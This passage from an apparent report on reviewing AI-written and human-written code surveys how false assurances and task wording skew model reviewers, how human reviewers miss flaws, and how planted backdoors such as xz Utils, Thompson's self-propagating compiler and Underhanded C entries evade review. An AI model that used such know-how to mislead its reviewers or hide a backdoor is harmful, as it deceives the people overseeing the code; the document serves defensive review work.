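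Liu and Gao therefore measure how far false notes move verdicts towards what the notes claim:

assurance shift = share judged safe with false assurances − share judged safe with true notes

alarm shift = share judged vulnerable with false alarms − share judged vulnerable with true notes

asymmetry = assurance shift − alarm shift

They calculate the assurance shift on vulnerable functions and the alarm shift on repaired ones. Suppose the invented model also flags 98 of 100 vulnerable functions when the notes are true, but only 88 when the notes give false assurances. Its "safe" verdicts rise from 2 to 12, so the assurance shift is 0.12 − 0.02 = 0.10. If false alarms raise its flags on repaired functions from 98 to 99, the alarm shift is 0.01 and the asymmetry is 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.09.

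This doesn't fully correct for the model's habits, because the alarms had only two verdicts left to change. That limit can explain an alarm shift near zero, but not one below zero. The researchers recorded a prediction and then ran seven new models. On average, the assurance shift was +0.11 and the alarm shift was −0.06, so the alarms tended to backfire. The average asymmetry was +0.16, and it was positive for six of the seven models.

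The exception, kimi-k2.6, flagged 79% of the functions and was hardly affected by either kind of false note. But a model that flags most functions can look immune to false notes when it isn't. For example, qwen-plus, which also flags most functions, lost only one point to false assurances on the main set but 11 points on a fresh one.

### Remedies for false assurances

The simplest remedy is to reword the notes or the instructions. When Liu and Gao first presented each assurance as a claim to verify, deepseek-chat's detection under false assurances rose from 64% to 82%. But they had picked this wording because it did best on those same functions. On 192 new pairs, detection rose only from 38% to 45%, which could be chance. A team that tunes its reviewer's instructions on a few dozen examples could easily make the same mistake, so it should keep some examples back for a final test.

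Printing the relevant line of code next to each note also didn't help, even when the line contradicted the note. Removing all assurances didn't help against the false ones, and it lowered detection by 10 points when the notes were true.

A separate checking step worked better:

1. One call gives the model the function and the list of claims. The model quotes the lines that decide each claim and marks it as confirmed, refuted or unclear.
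2. A second call asks for the verdict. It includes the confirmed claims, labels the unclear ones, and lists the refuted ones as contradicted by the code.

The researchers finalized this procedure before testing it once on 300 unseen pairs. Under false assurances, deepseek-chat's detection rose from 54% to 66%, and it did not fall when the notes were true. For qwen-plus, detection rose from 78% to 84% under false assurances and fell by five points when the notes were true, but both changes may be due to chance. In earlier trials, listing the refuted claims had worked better than leaving them out.

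This is promising, but deepseek-chat still missed a third of the vulnerable functions. The study also included no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and most of its models ran with reasoning switched off. The models saw only single functions, so an agent that can explore a repository might check more on its own. It might also encounter assurances that are harder to refute than those in the study.

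### How the wording of the task changes the verdict

The person who sets up a model reviewer can also influence it without making any claim about the code. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) kept the code fixed and changed the author's reputation, the wording of the task or the result of an earlier analysis. They tested a reassuring and an alarming version of each on eight models. The wording of the task had the largest effect, an average difference in recall of 33% relative to a neutral request. The earlier result made a difference of 24%, and the author's reputation 18%.

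In one comparison, the researchers asked models either to verify that code followed secure coding guidelines or to identify violations of them. This table shows how many percentage points higher the rates were when the models looked for violations in C and C++ code:

| Model | Recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +16.9 | +23.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | +11.5 | +13.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +5.6 | +7.6 |
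| LLaMA 3.3 | +29.7 | +25.7 |

The models became more willing to flag code but no better at telling vulnerable functions from repaired ones. Across all the experiments, recall and false alarms rose and fell together by almost the same amount. Asking for violations may still be right for the infusion pump, but somebody then has to check the extra findings, some of which will be right only by accident. GPT-5.2 correctly identified the flaw in only two of nine cases where information about the author changed its verdict on a vulnerable function from "safe" to "vulnerable".

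Showing a model reviewer an earlier verdict is risky because the effect is hard to predict. Claude Sonnet 4.6's detection rate for the C and C++ flaws was 28 percentage points higher when it was told that an earlier analysis had marked the code vulnerable than when it was told the analysis had marked the code safe. For GPT-5.2, the rate was 9 points lower in the same comparison. A team that wants an independent opinion from a second model shouldn't show it the first model's verdict.

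Shahriar and colleagues found that such cues mostly change a model's general willingness to flag code, whereas Liu and Gao found that models treat alarms and assurances differently. The kind of information in the cues may explain these results. A note about a missing check gives the model a specific place to look, which a bare verdict does not.

### Turning assurances into questions

Liu and Gao advise developers to prioritize checking a tool's guarantees over its alarms, and to check those guarantees outside the call that produces the verdict. It seems sensible to treat every assurance of safety the same way, whether it comes from a tool, a comment, a description or an earlier approval. Some systems go further and withhold an agent's own explanations from the model that approves its actions.

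Suppose the web shop's agent writes that nothing uses the customer field any more. The shop can have a separate call search for every place that reads the field and quote the lines, instead of passing the claim on as background. If the call finds the nightly export, the final review should include both the claim and the line that contradicts it. If the call finds nothing, the claim is confirmed only for the code it searched, and a person still has to ask about uses elsewhere.

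## Using human reviewers

Human review is useful partly because people may know things that no search of the code can reveal, such as that the web shop's accountant copies the customer field into a spreadsheet. But people also miss many faults, and in experiments the share they caught depended heavily on what the researchers had asked them to look for.

### From inspection meetings to pull requests

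In 1976, Michael Fagan of IBM described a formal procedure called code inspection. Each member of a small team studies the code alone, and then the team meets. One member goes through all of the code piece by piece and explains what it does, while the others follow at that pace and look for errors. The team records the errors without trying to fix them. The author then fixes them, and a moderator checks that the fixes are complete.

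Most organisations now use something lighter, such as the pull-request review. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) explain in *Less is More: Supporting Developers in Vulnerability Detection during Code Review* that reviewers now work at separate times, through a tool, and look at changes instead of whole programs. This saves a lot of time but drops the structure that was meant to make inspections reliable, so the outcome is less predictable. The reviewer decides how much of the surrounding code to open and when to stop, and the approval doesn't show how long they spent reading.

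Mäntylä and Lassenius, whose classification Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) used in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, found that 77% of the issues reviewers raised were about things that affect how easy the code is to maintain, such as its documentation or structure, and only 23% were about what the code did. So a reviewer can leave many comments without having looked hard for anything that could do harm.

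### What reviewers miss

In a study published in 2013, Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application for security. The application had seven known vulnerabilities of three common types, including SQL injection, in which a visitor's input becomes part of a database command. Nobody found all seven. More experienced developers weren't necessarily more accurate, and reviewers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones. According to Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, Edmundson's team warned that manual review could be impractically expensive because it takes several people to find a vulnerability.

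Those developers knew they were looking for security flaws, which a reviewer of an ordinary pull request may not be thinking about. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) therefore began by simply asking participants to review code. The 146 participants, most of them working developers, read a Java change of about 140 lines that managed employees' vacations. One version contained an SQL injection flaw. The other did not check the range of a number, so a user could gain an unfair benefit by entering a negative one.

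After this first review, the researchers told everyone that the change contained a vulnerability, without saying what or where it was. Anyone who had missed it could look again.

| | SQL injection | Unchecked number |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 80 | 66 |
| Found it in the first review | 52 (65%) | 14 (21%) |
| Found it after the warning | 13 (16%) | 7 (11%) |
| Never found it | 15 (19%) | 45 (68%) |

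(The published text gives 18% for the 14 out of 66, but the correct figure is 21%.)

Both flaws occur because the program trusts its input. SQL injection is a textbook pattern that many developers recognise on sight, but a reviewer will notice the unchecked number only by considering what a negative value would do. The warning helped 13 of the 28 people who had missed the SQL injection, but only 7 of the 52 who had missed the unchecked number. This is discouraging for the infusion pump, because a wrong dose at an unusual body weight is much more like the unchecked number.

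The experiment had no group that looked again without a warning, so some of the 20 late discoveries may be due to the second look alone. The change also contained an ordinary bug, which 76 people found in the first review and nobody found in the second. This is some evidence against that explanation, but the warning may also have drawn attention away from ordinary bugs. Finding one fault can also end the search for others. Eight of the people who never found the unchecked number said they had mistaken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability.

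### Security instructions and checklists

Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues tested more directly whether telling reviewers what to look for helps. They had 150 people review a 160-line Java change that registered users for a web service and contained two security flaws. When a database error occurred, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break.

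The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. The first was asked only to review the code. The second was also told that the researchers were interested in security, and was given a definition of a vulnerability. The other two groups received the same instructions as the second, plus a checklist of either 22 items or 7 items chosen to fit this change. Both checklists had items that pointed to the two flaws.

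| Group | People | Found the password in the log | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request to review | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Security instruction | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Instruction and 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Instruction and 7-item checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

(For the last figure, the published table has 61%, but 28 out of 41 is 68%.)

Across both flaws, the first group found 8 out of a possible 66 (12%), and the second group, which received the instruction, found 44 out of 82 (54%). The second group's share was about four and a half times as high, which is a very large effect for one instruction. According to the paper's summary, the instruction made people eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure is a ratio of odds and is easy to misread.

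It can be compared with the effect of adding reviewers. If each person has a probability p of finding a flaw, the chance that at least one of k people chosen at random finds it is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Without the instruction, a reviewer had a 7/33 chance of finding the MD5 problem. Four such reviewers would have a 1 − (26/33)^4 ≈ 61% chance of finding it between them, about the same as one reviewer with the instruction. For the password in the log, it would take about twenty reviewers without the instruction to match one with it. That estimate depends on the single person who found the password, who worked at a bank that sends its staff warnings about sensitive data in logs.

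Most developers seem to know that security matters but don't think of it unless something reminds them. For *Software Security during Modern Code Review*, Braz and Bacchelli (2022) surveyed 182 practitioners. When asked what they look for in a review, only 9 mentioned security. After the survey raised the subject, 111 said they always consider it.

The checklists had no clear benefit beyond that of the instruction. Groups of about 40 people are too small to rule out a difference of 10 or even 20 percentage points, so checklists may help somewhat. But more than half of the people given the tailored checklist still missed the password in the log. Some participants read the checklist only after finishing the review. Others lacked the knowledge to answer its questions. A checklist can remind people to check the method of protection without teaching them which methods are safe, and one participant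 thought that MD5 was a good choice.

This suggests that a request to review the web shop's migration should name the harm to look for. "Could this script destroy data that we still need?" is likely to work better than "Please review". Making the question even narrower may not help further, since the tailored checklist was much more specific than the instruction and did not do clearly better. Somebody also has to think of the right harm to ask about. The instruction may also have increased false alarms, as similar wording did when Shahriar and colleagues tried it on models, but the experiment scored only whether people found the two flaws.

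### When a model has reviewed the code first

Reviewers now often open a pull request that already has a model's comments on it. Tufano and colleagues tested how this affects them. They planted 48 issues, ranging from duplicated code to logic errors, in twelve short programs and analysed 72 reviews by 29 developers with a median of ten years' programming experience. The developers worked alone in a third of the reviews, started from a GPT-4 review in another third, and started from a review that listed every planted issue and nothing else in the rest. The researchers had prepared this last review themselves but told participants that it was automatically generated.

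| | No model review | GPT-4 review | Perfect review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted issues found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Issues reported per review (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines commented on, across all reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |

With GPT-4's help, people reported more issues but found no more of the planted ones. They kept 89% of the issues GPT-4 raised. Two outside developers rated the extra issues from GPT-4 as less serious, on average, than the planted ones. GPT-4 also missed some serious faults, including a number converter that used base 8 instead of base 16.

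GPT-4's own reviews had mentioned 42% of the planted issues on average. If people had searched as carefully as they did alone, and if their misses had been unrelated to GPT-4's, the two together should have found roughly

1 − (1 − 0.42) × (1 − 0.50) = 71%

The actual figure was 50%. This may be because GPT-4 mostly found what people would have found anyway. But reviewers who started from its comments also tended to stay on the lines it had marked, which suggests they searched less.

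Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to trust automated advice too much and check less for oneself. It can lead people to accept a wrong suggestion or overlook a problem the system didn't mention. The second effect fits the experiment well. The reviewers were no more confident with a model's review than without one, so a team can't expect people to notice that they are searching less. Even the perfect review didn't save the reviewers time, because they still had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

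GPT-4 is an old model, and current ones would find more. The perfect review shows that people will keep good findings, so a better model should increase the total number found. But people are then needed mainly to find what the model misses, and its comments seem to discourage them from looking for it. These misses still matter, because the best model in the tests by Yang, He and colleagues missed about 28% of the bugs, all of which people had found during review or after merging.

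Tufano and colleagues suggest showing human reviewers the model's review only after they have submitted their own comments. They didn't test this, but it takes little effort and makes the two reviews more nearly independent. For the infusion pump, where a missed fault could injure someone, this order seems clearly worth the extra reading.

Explanations don't obviously solve the problem. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people real code changes with a model's recommendation to accept or reject them. The recommendations came alone, with review comments, or with both comments and notes on the lines that had mattered most. People trusted the version with both most, rating it 3.99 out of 5, but they agreed most often (89%) with the version that had only comments. The fuller explanations may have led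 them to question the advice more. But the experiment didn't test how people respond to wrong advice, so it can't show which version best protects against it.

### How people review code that an agent wrote

Believing that a model wrote the code seems to make people look longer but not more thoroughly. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, an eye-tracking experiment by Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), 32 practitioners reviewed four short Python files. People had written all of the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a language model for some participants and left the same passages unlabelled for others. Participants spent more time looking at labelled passages, up to 60% more for complex ones. The distance their eyes jumped between stops, which the researchers used as a measure of thoroughness, was about the same with or without the label.

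The label included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants used it in their review, so part of the extra time may have gone into comparing the prompt with the code. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers didn't score whether anyone found them.

Project records show how people behave over a longer period. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,429 reviews of coding agents' pull requests in 2025, by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten. It compares each reviewer's earlier reviews with their later ones. Approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of people's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects did not rise over those months.

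This looks like people getting used to agents' code and checking it less, but it could also be a sensible response to better code. The agents were updated during 2025, and the researchers did not measure whether their code improved. The drop in comments is weaker evidence of less checking than it seems, because a reviewer who finds fewer problems will also write less. *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, a 2026 follow-up, expected the wording of comments to show declining effort too, but its simple measures of wording did not show it.

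The median wait from opening a pull request to its review also grew, from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Reviewers may have had longer queues, but the wait doesn't measure how long they spent reading or how tired they were. Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and rechecking long runs of approvals by the same person, but they tested neither remedy.

In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that more than half of the agent-written changes merged in mid-2025 had received no human review. By early 2026 this share had fallen towards the rate for human-written changes, which stayed at about 14%. They present this as contradicting the evidence of habituation, but both could be true if people are reviewing more of the agents' changes while demanding less of each one. They also warn that some of these trends reverse depending on how reviews are counted.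 For 40.1% of agent-written changes, the only person who looked at the change was the developer who had started the agent. Agent-written changes get more independent review than human-written ones if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests, but this figure has a similar problem. In projects that also had human-written pull requests in the sample, 29% of the agents' pull requests had no recorded review, compared with 35% of the human-written ones. By the paper's counts, about 30% of the agents' pull requests in those projects had at least one human reviewer, as did about 31% of the human-written ones.

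The larger difference was in what people wrote. On the agents' pull requests, 26% of human comments were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix an error, compared with under 2% on human-written ones. Even the comments that weren't instructions included short notes such as "done" and "thanks". It is therefore worth reading some comments before counting them as a sign of human oversight.

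Each agent-written change may also take more work to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code. It also cites a study of 294 repositories that reported growing pressure from AI-generated contributions.

### What practitioners say about the work

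Surveys and essays offer reasons for these patterns but don't measure how many faults people miss. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, who generally didn't reject a change just because an AI had written it. They were more willing to review such a change if it was limited in scope, came with a reason and evidence of testing, and had a person who would answer questions and maintain the code. Without these, the reviewer has to do work the author skipped, so an approver can reasonably send the change back before reading it closely.

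Spinellis (2026) argues in the essay *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* that language models produce code that looks plausible even when it is wrong, which makes its faults harder to notice. People also tend to overestimate how well they understand a mechanism until they have to explain it. A programmer who changes unfamiliar code by hand soon discovers any misunderstanding because the work goes badly, but someone who approves an agent's change may not discover theirs if the automatic tests pass. The argument is plausible, but the psychological studies behind it weren't about reviewing AI-written code.

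*What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) describes an experiment that would answer more of these questions, but it was still only planned in October 2026. Developers would review agents' changes with either the diff alone or the diff plus the prompt, a short summary or the full record of the agent's session. The experiment would measure defects found, false alarms, correct decisions and time. Until there are results, we can only guess whether a reviewer of the web shop's migration would do better with the agent's whole session or without it.

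### Reviewing for reasons other than bugs

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues point to research showing that, besides finding bugs, review spreads knowledge, trains newcomers, keeps a team aware of what its members are doing, and gives people a say in what enters the project. In the blog posts and forum discussions they analysed, a recurring worry was that developers would stop building the understanding that review used to require. Some practitioners argue that models can take over review entirely. The best models now find so many bugs that the case would be fairly strong for low-risk changes if finding bugs were review's only purpose.

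These benefits matter most when something goes wrong. If the web shop's migration fails halfway, someone may have only minutes to work out what the script was doing and which parts to undo. A person who has read the script closely is much better prepared than one who has read only a model's verdict. The same person can also take responsibility for the decision and ask the accountant before the migration deletes the column.

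A quick approval brings none of these benefits, even though the project's records count it as human review. In Fagan's meetings, one member had to explain the code to the others, who would soon notice if that member hadn't understood it. Pull requests don't require this, but the person who must approve the migration can still ask the reviewer for an explanation.

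## Looking for flaws put in on purpose

Reviewers normally assume that the author was trying to write working code, but someone who plants a flaw designs it so that the code looks ordinary and keeps passing its tests. An accidental bug can affect everyday inputs, and then ordinary use exposes it. Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026), in *Not In My Git Yard*, describe an official release of the file server vsFTPd that attackers had altered to give full control of the machine to anyone who logged in with a username containing ":)". All other usernames worked as before, so a normal set of tests would have passed.

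The best model reviewers catch about three quarters of known faults in real changes, but most of those faults were accidental. Reviewers could catch a smaller share of planted flaws, because an attacker can avoid what they usually look for. They could also catch a larger share of some backdoors, which eventually have to do something conspicuous, such as running a command. Only experiments with planted flaws can measure how many they catch.

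A reviewer often can't tell from the code whether a flaw was deliberate. *Initial Analysis of Underhanded Source Code* (Wheeler, 2020) cites a 2003 attempt to subvert the Linux kernel by leaving out a single character. The attacker wrote =, which sets a value in C, instead of ==, which compares two values. Programmers also make this mistake by accident. The reviewer can refuse the change without knowing whether it was deliberate, but the answer affects how much to trust the same author's other submissions.

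### The xz Utils backdoor

In March 2024, Andres Freund noticed that logging in to a Linux machine over ssh, the standard method of remote login, was using a lot of processor time. A failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) traced the delay to xz Utils, a compression package that many other programs depend on. Versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 contained a backdoor that interfered with the login check. Few Linux distributions had adopted these versions, most of them only in pre-release editions.

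Most of the backdoor was in the project's public repository, disguised as compressed test files. The code that activated it was in a build script that appeared only in the release packages, the archives from which distributions build their own copies. The project's original maintainer, known on GitHub as Larhzu, confirms that this trigger code was never in the repository and that the files are harmless without it. A reviewer could therefore have read all the source code in the repository without seeing a working backdoor, but could have noticed that no test in version 5.6.0 used the new "test" files.

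Comparing the release package with the repository would have revealed the script. Its presence alone might not have raised an alarm, since release packages often include build files that the repository lacks. But this script was an altered copy of one from gnulib, a public collection of shared code. In a reply to Freund on the same mailing list, sjw (2024) compared the two versions, and the added lines stand out. A reviewer who finds an extra file in a package should therefore look for its published original.

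The signature on the package did not help, because it correctly identified Jia Tan, the project co-maintainer who had created and signed both releases. People running the software could also have missed the backdoor, because it went into the program only when somebody built a Debian or RPM package on one common type of Linux machine.

In the same reply, sjw points out another suspicious edit, in version 5.6.1. The build compiled a tiny test program to check whether the system supported Landlock, a Linux sandbox. A stray full stop kept the program from ever compiling, so the build treated Landlock as missing and left the sandbox out without an error message. This may have done no harm, because sjw knew of no distribution that used that build method. A reviewer could easily overlook the full stop, but could still ask what happens if the check fails and whether anyone would notice.

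Cleaning up took two months. Larhzu published notes from a review of the project, along with new releases, on May 29.

### Source code and the program built from it

Building from the reviewed source would have kept the xz trigger out, but it still relies on the compiler, the program that translates source code into something a computer can run. In a lecture on receiving the Turing Award, Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, explained how a compiler could put a flaw into a program whose source code is clean:

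1. Thompson altered the C compiler so that, whenever it compiled the Unix login program, the result also accepted a password that Thompson knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have seen this.
2. A second alteration made the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both alterations into the new compiler it was building.
3. Thompson compiled the altered source once, installed the result, and removed both alterations from the source.

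After that, the source code of the login program and the compiler was clean, yet every compiler built with the installed one contained both alterations. Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects people who run untrusted code. He noted that the same could be done with an assembler, a loader or processor microcode.

There is a published way to check a compiler. Wheeler, in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, proposes using a second compiler that the reviewer trusts. Call the suspect compiler A, its source code S, and the trusted compiler T:

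- Compile S with T. Call the result B.
- Compile S with B. Call the result C.
- Compare C with A, bit for bit.

Suppose A is a compiler's executable file, S is its source code, and B is the result of compiling S with a different compiler, T. A and B will normally differ, because T translates code in its own way. But if A has no hidden additions, both follow S, so they should translate any given program identically. Compiling S with B produces C. If A was compiled from S by a compiler that also followed S, A and C should be identical files, and a hidden addition in A would show up as a difference. The comparison works only if T doesn't contain the same addition and the compiler always gives the same output for the same input.

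Few people who approve changes will ever do this. An easier check is for two parties to build the same source independently and compare the results. A match is good evidence that the program came from that source, unless both parties used the same corrupted compiler.

### Short programs that mislead

Planted flaws can hide in short, clear code. The Underhanded C Contest asks programmers for innocent-looking code that secretly misbehaves, and Åkesson adds in *Faking Fissile Material* that the misbehaviour should look like an accidental bug if anyone finds it. The 2015 task was to write software for a nuclear disarmament inspection that compared the gamma rays from a warhead with a reference pattern, but secretly let a country pass off a fake.

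The winning entry, by Åkesson, has 66 lines in three files. According to an explanation by Elaine Ou, which Wheeler quotes, one file used a name for an 8-byte number type, and another used the same name for a 4-byte type. The comparison therefore read each number as two, and every other value came out as zero. Each file looks correct on its own, so a reviewer has to check that the files are consistent with each other.

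According to Craver (2016), in *Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest*, about a third of the more than 40 entries relied on NaN ("not a number"), the special value that a computer produces for calculations such as 0 divided by 0. If a program asks whether NaN is larger or smaller than some number, the answer is always "no". This matters for the infusion pump, whose software might check the dose in either of these ways:

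```
if (dose > max_dose) refuse(); else deliver();
if (dose <= max_dose) deliver(); else refuse();
```

The two lines behave the same for every ordinary number, but if an earlier calculation has gone wrong and the dose is NaN, the first line delivers it and the second blocks it. So a reviewer should check what a safety test does when its input makes no sense, whether or not anyone meant harm.

We can't use the contest to estimate how often reviewers would miss such code, because the organisers publish the cleverest entries and the judges knew that every entry was malicious. The judges found some entries suspicious because the code was needlessly complicated. One entry copied an array into a linked list before a comparison that a simple loop could have done.

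Wheeler looked at several contests of this kind and found that many entries exploited a small number of well-known programming mistakes. Automatic formatting, colour-coded display and compiler warnings expose many of these mistakes. Wheeler tried a small set of such measures on the entries to one contest from 2004 and concluded that they can reduce the risk significantly. They don't replace careful reading, since Wheeler opened one deceptive Python program in an editor that coloured comments differently from code and still didn't notice the difference in colour. Many winning entries in a cryptography contest depended on highly technical weaknesses, which only a specialist is likely to catch.

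### CriticGPT and bugs inserted for an experiment

OpenAI used planted bugs to train and test CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that wrote criticism of code (McAleese, Pokorny et al., *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). It paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers to programming questions and describe each bug as if they had caught it in review. Other contractors then reviewed the altered code. These reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, took about fifty minutes per example, and could run the code, whereas CriticGPT could only read it.

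CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. People who compared the reviews without knowing who had written them preferred CriticGPT's to the contractors' more than 80% of the time. On code with mistakes ChatGPT had made naturally, they preferred CriticGPT's reviews 63% of the time. The models also reported more nonexistent bugs than people did. When contractors started from CriticGPT's comments, they caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

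The way the contractors chose the bugs also shows why recall depends on who is choosing. They had a model reviewer at hand and were asked to keep a bug only if the model missed it in at least one of three attempts. If the model spots a certain bug with probability p each time, the chance that the bug qualifies is

1 − p^3

Suppose that half of the bugs people think of are easy, with p = 0.9, and half are harder, with p = 0.5. The model's recall on all of them is 70%. But only 27% of the easy bugs qualify, compared with about 88% of the harder ones, so its recall on the bugs that remain is

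(0.27 × 0.9 + 0.88 × 0.5) / (0.27 + 0.88) ≈ 59%

The model is no worse than before, but someone chose the bugs with it in mind. Although the contractors didn't apply the rule strictly, choosing bugs this way makes it more impressive that the models beat people.

These bugs only approximate the ones an attacker would write. The contractors wanted bugs that were hard to spot, not ones that would give somebody secret access, and the programs were short. OpenAI later wrote that CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for practical use. In more recent experiments, one model writes backdoored code and another reviews it. The reviewer catches many of the flaws but not all.

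### Searching compiled programs for backdoors

Sometimes the reviewer has to work from the compiled program, because the supplier keeps the source secret or because, as with xz, the source may not match. Compilation removes most of the names and structure that make code readable. In *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can find backdoors despite this. They added backdoors to open-source network programs, compiled them, and gave the results to AI agents with tools that translate machine code back into something like C. In most tasks, an agent had to give the location of the function containing the backdoor to succeed.

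Claude Opus 4.6 found 49% of the backdoors, although the researchers thought a skilled person would spot them fairly easily. On clean programs, the models falsely reported a backdoor or another problem 28% of the time.

In one failure, the researchers had added seven lines to dnsmasq, a program that assigns network addresses, so that it would run any command that arrived in a certain kind of message. Opus 4.6 found the function and saw that it ran a command, but decided this was probably dnsmasq's normal way of running scripts and moved on without checking where the command came from. Here the model failed to check its own assumption, but models also tend to accept false assurances from analysis tools without checking them.

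Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* reports detection and false alarms separately. A GPT-5.2 version of Codex found 46% of the backdoors and raised no false alarms, while Gemini 3.1 Pro found 49% but flagged 17% of the clean programs. The benchmark has only 33 tasks, some of which test other skills, so a model that raised no false alarms could easily have a true false-alarm rate of several percent.

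Suppose one program in 1,000 has a backdoor. Among 1,000 programs, a reviewer with Gemini's rates would find on average 0.49 backdoors and raise 170 false alarms, so only about one warning in 350 would be right. A reviewer with Codex's rates would be much more useful, but a clean result would only cut the chance of a backdoor from 0.1% to about 0.05%.

Newer models would probably do better. The best score on this benchmark rose from 21% for a model released in March 2025 to 49% for one released in February 2026, and the table includes none of today's leading models. Source code is also easier to read than machine code, so these figures don't measure how often a model would miss a backdoor in an ordinary diff.

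When the code can safely run in a sandbox, running it can help a lot. Kokkonis and colleagues built a tool called Lily that compares a new version of a program with the old one. It feeds the new version altered inputs for ten minutes and records the kinds of request the program makes to the operating system on each input, such as opening a file or starting another program. It raises an alarm if an input leads to a combination of kinds that the new version doesn't normally produce and that the old version doesn't produce on the same input.

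| Reviewer | Method | Backdoors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.2) | Analyses the compiled program | 46% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Analyses the compiled program | 49% | 17% |
| Lily, single changes | Runs old and new versions | 90% | 0.2% |
| Lily, whole releases | Runs old and new versions | 83% | 4.3% |

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Lily had an older, clean version to work from and the models didn't. The programs and backdoors were different too. Lily's tests included only 13 backdoors, three of them from real attacks, and xz wasn't among them. In a separate measurement on ordinary changes, the ten-minute runs reached only about 32% of the relevant lines on average. Lily can still save a reviewer a lot of reading. For the altered vsFTPd release, it narrowed 1,407 lines of differences to seven.

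### Checks against planted flaws

Reviewers should first confirm that the code they read is the code that will be built. The web shop can record the exact version of the migration that the reviewer read and let its deployment system run only that version. If the code arrives as a package, somebody should compare the package with the repository and account for every difference. Build scripts, settings and data files also need review, because the xz attack used a build script and test files and left the readable compression code largely unchanged.

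Code with no stated purpose is worth asking about, even when it looks harmless. "Which test uses this file?" would have been a good question about xz, and asking it takes no security expertise. In the web shop's change, a line that touches the payments table should prompt the same kind of question, because the task was to remove a customer field. The reviewer should then check the answer against the code. Opus 4.6 had a plausible explanation for the command in dnsmasq, but tracing the command to its origin would have shown that the explanation was wrong.

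Insisting on simple code also helps. Wheeler notes that reviewers can treat code that is hard to understand as untrustworthy without first proving that it does anything wrong. This used to take a lot of work because a person had to rewrite the code. An agent can often produce a plainer version in minutes, so an approver who can't follow part of the infusion pump's dose calculation can send it back with little delay. The plainer version needs its own full review, since the rewrite may have changed what the code does.

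## Reviewing an agent's plan before work begins

A reviewer who reads an agent's plan can object before the agent has written any code or changed anything. Rejecting a mistaken plan wastes only the time it took to write, which is less than would be lost by catching the mistake later. But a plan can rest on wrong beliefs about the current state of the system, and the agent may not follow it.

### Questions to ask of a plan

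A useful plan gives the tool, the target and the expected result of each step. A reviewer can go through the web shop agent's plan for removing the customer field like this:

| Step | What it touches | Can the shop undo it? | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the code | Nothing | Nothing to undo | All the code that uses the field is in this repository |
| Delete every use | Files in the repository | Yes, from the version history | The search found every use |
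| Write the script | One new file | Yes | The column has the same name in the live database |
| Run the script | The live database | Only by restoring a backup | Nobody needs the data, and the live site no longer reads the column |

The reviewer should also ask whether each step serves the request. All four steps do here, but if the plan also included deleting old customer accounts, the reviewer should strike that step out, even if it sounds sensible. The reviewer should spend most of the time on the last row, because that is where a wrong assumption in any earlier row would cause damage.

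Agents can check their own plans against some of these questions. *SIEVE* (2025) describes a defence against malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. In this defence, the planning model checks whether each step is necessary, where the plan is most likely to fail, and whether the plan assumes anything about the current date or other real-world data. If the plan does make such an assumption, the model should add a step to look the fact up. The shop's reviewer can ask for the same change, replacing the assumption that "nobody needs the data" with a step in which the agent lists every job that reads the column and a person asks the staff whether they need it.

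### Checking preconditions and effects

Formal plan checking treats each action as having preconditions, which are facts that must hold before it, and effects, which are the facts it changes. Researchers usually write these in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, give the standard definition of a valid plan. Starting from a state s₀, each action aₜ leads to a new state

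sₜ = γ(sₜ₋₁, aₜ)

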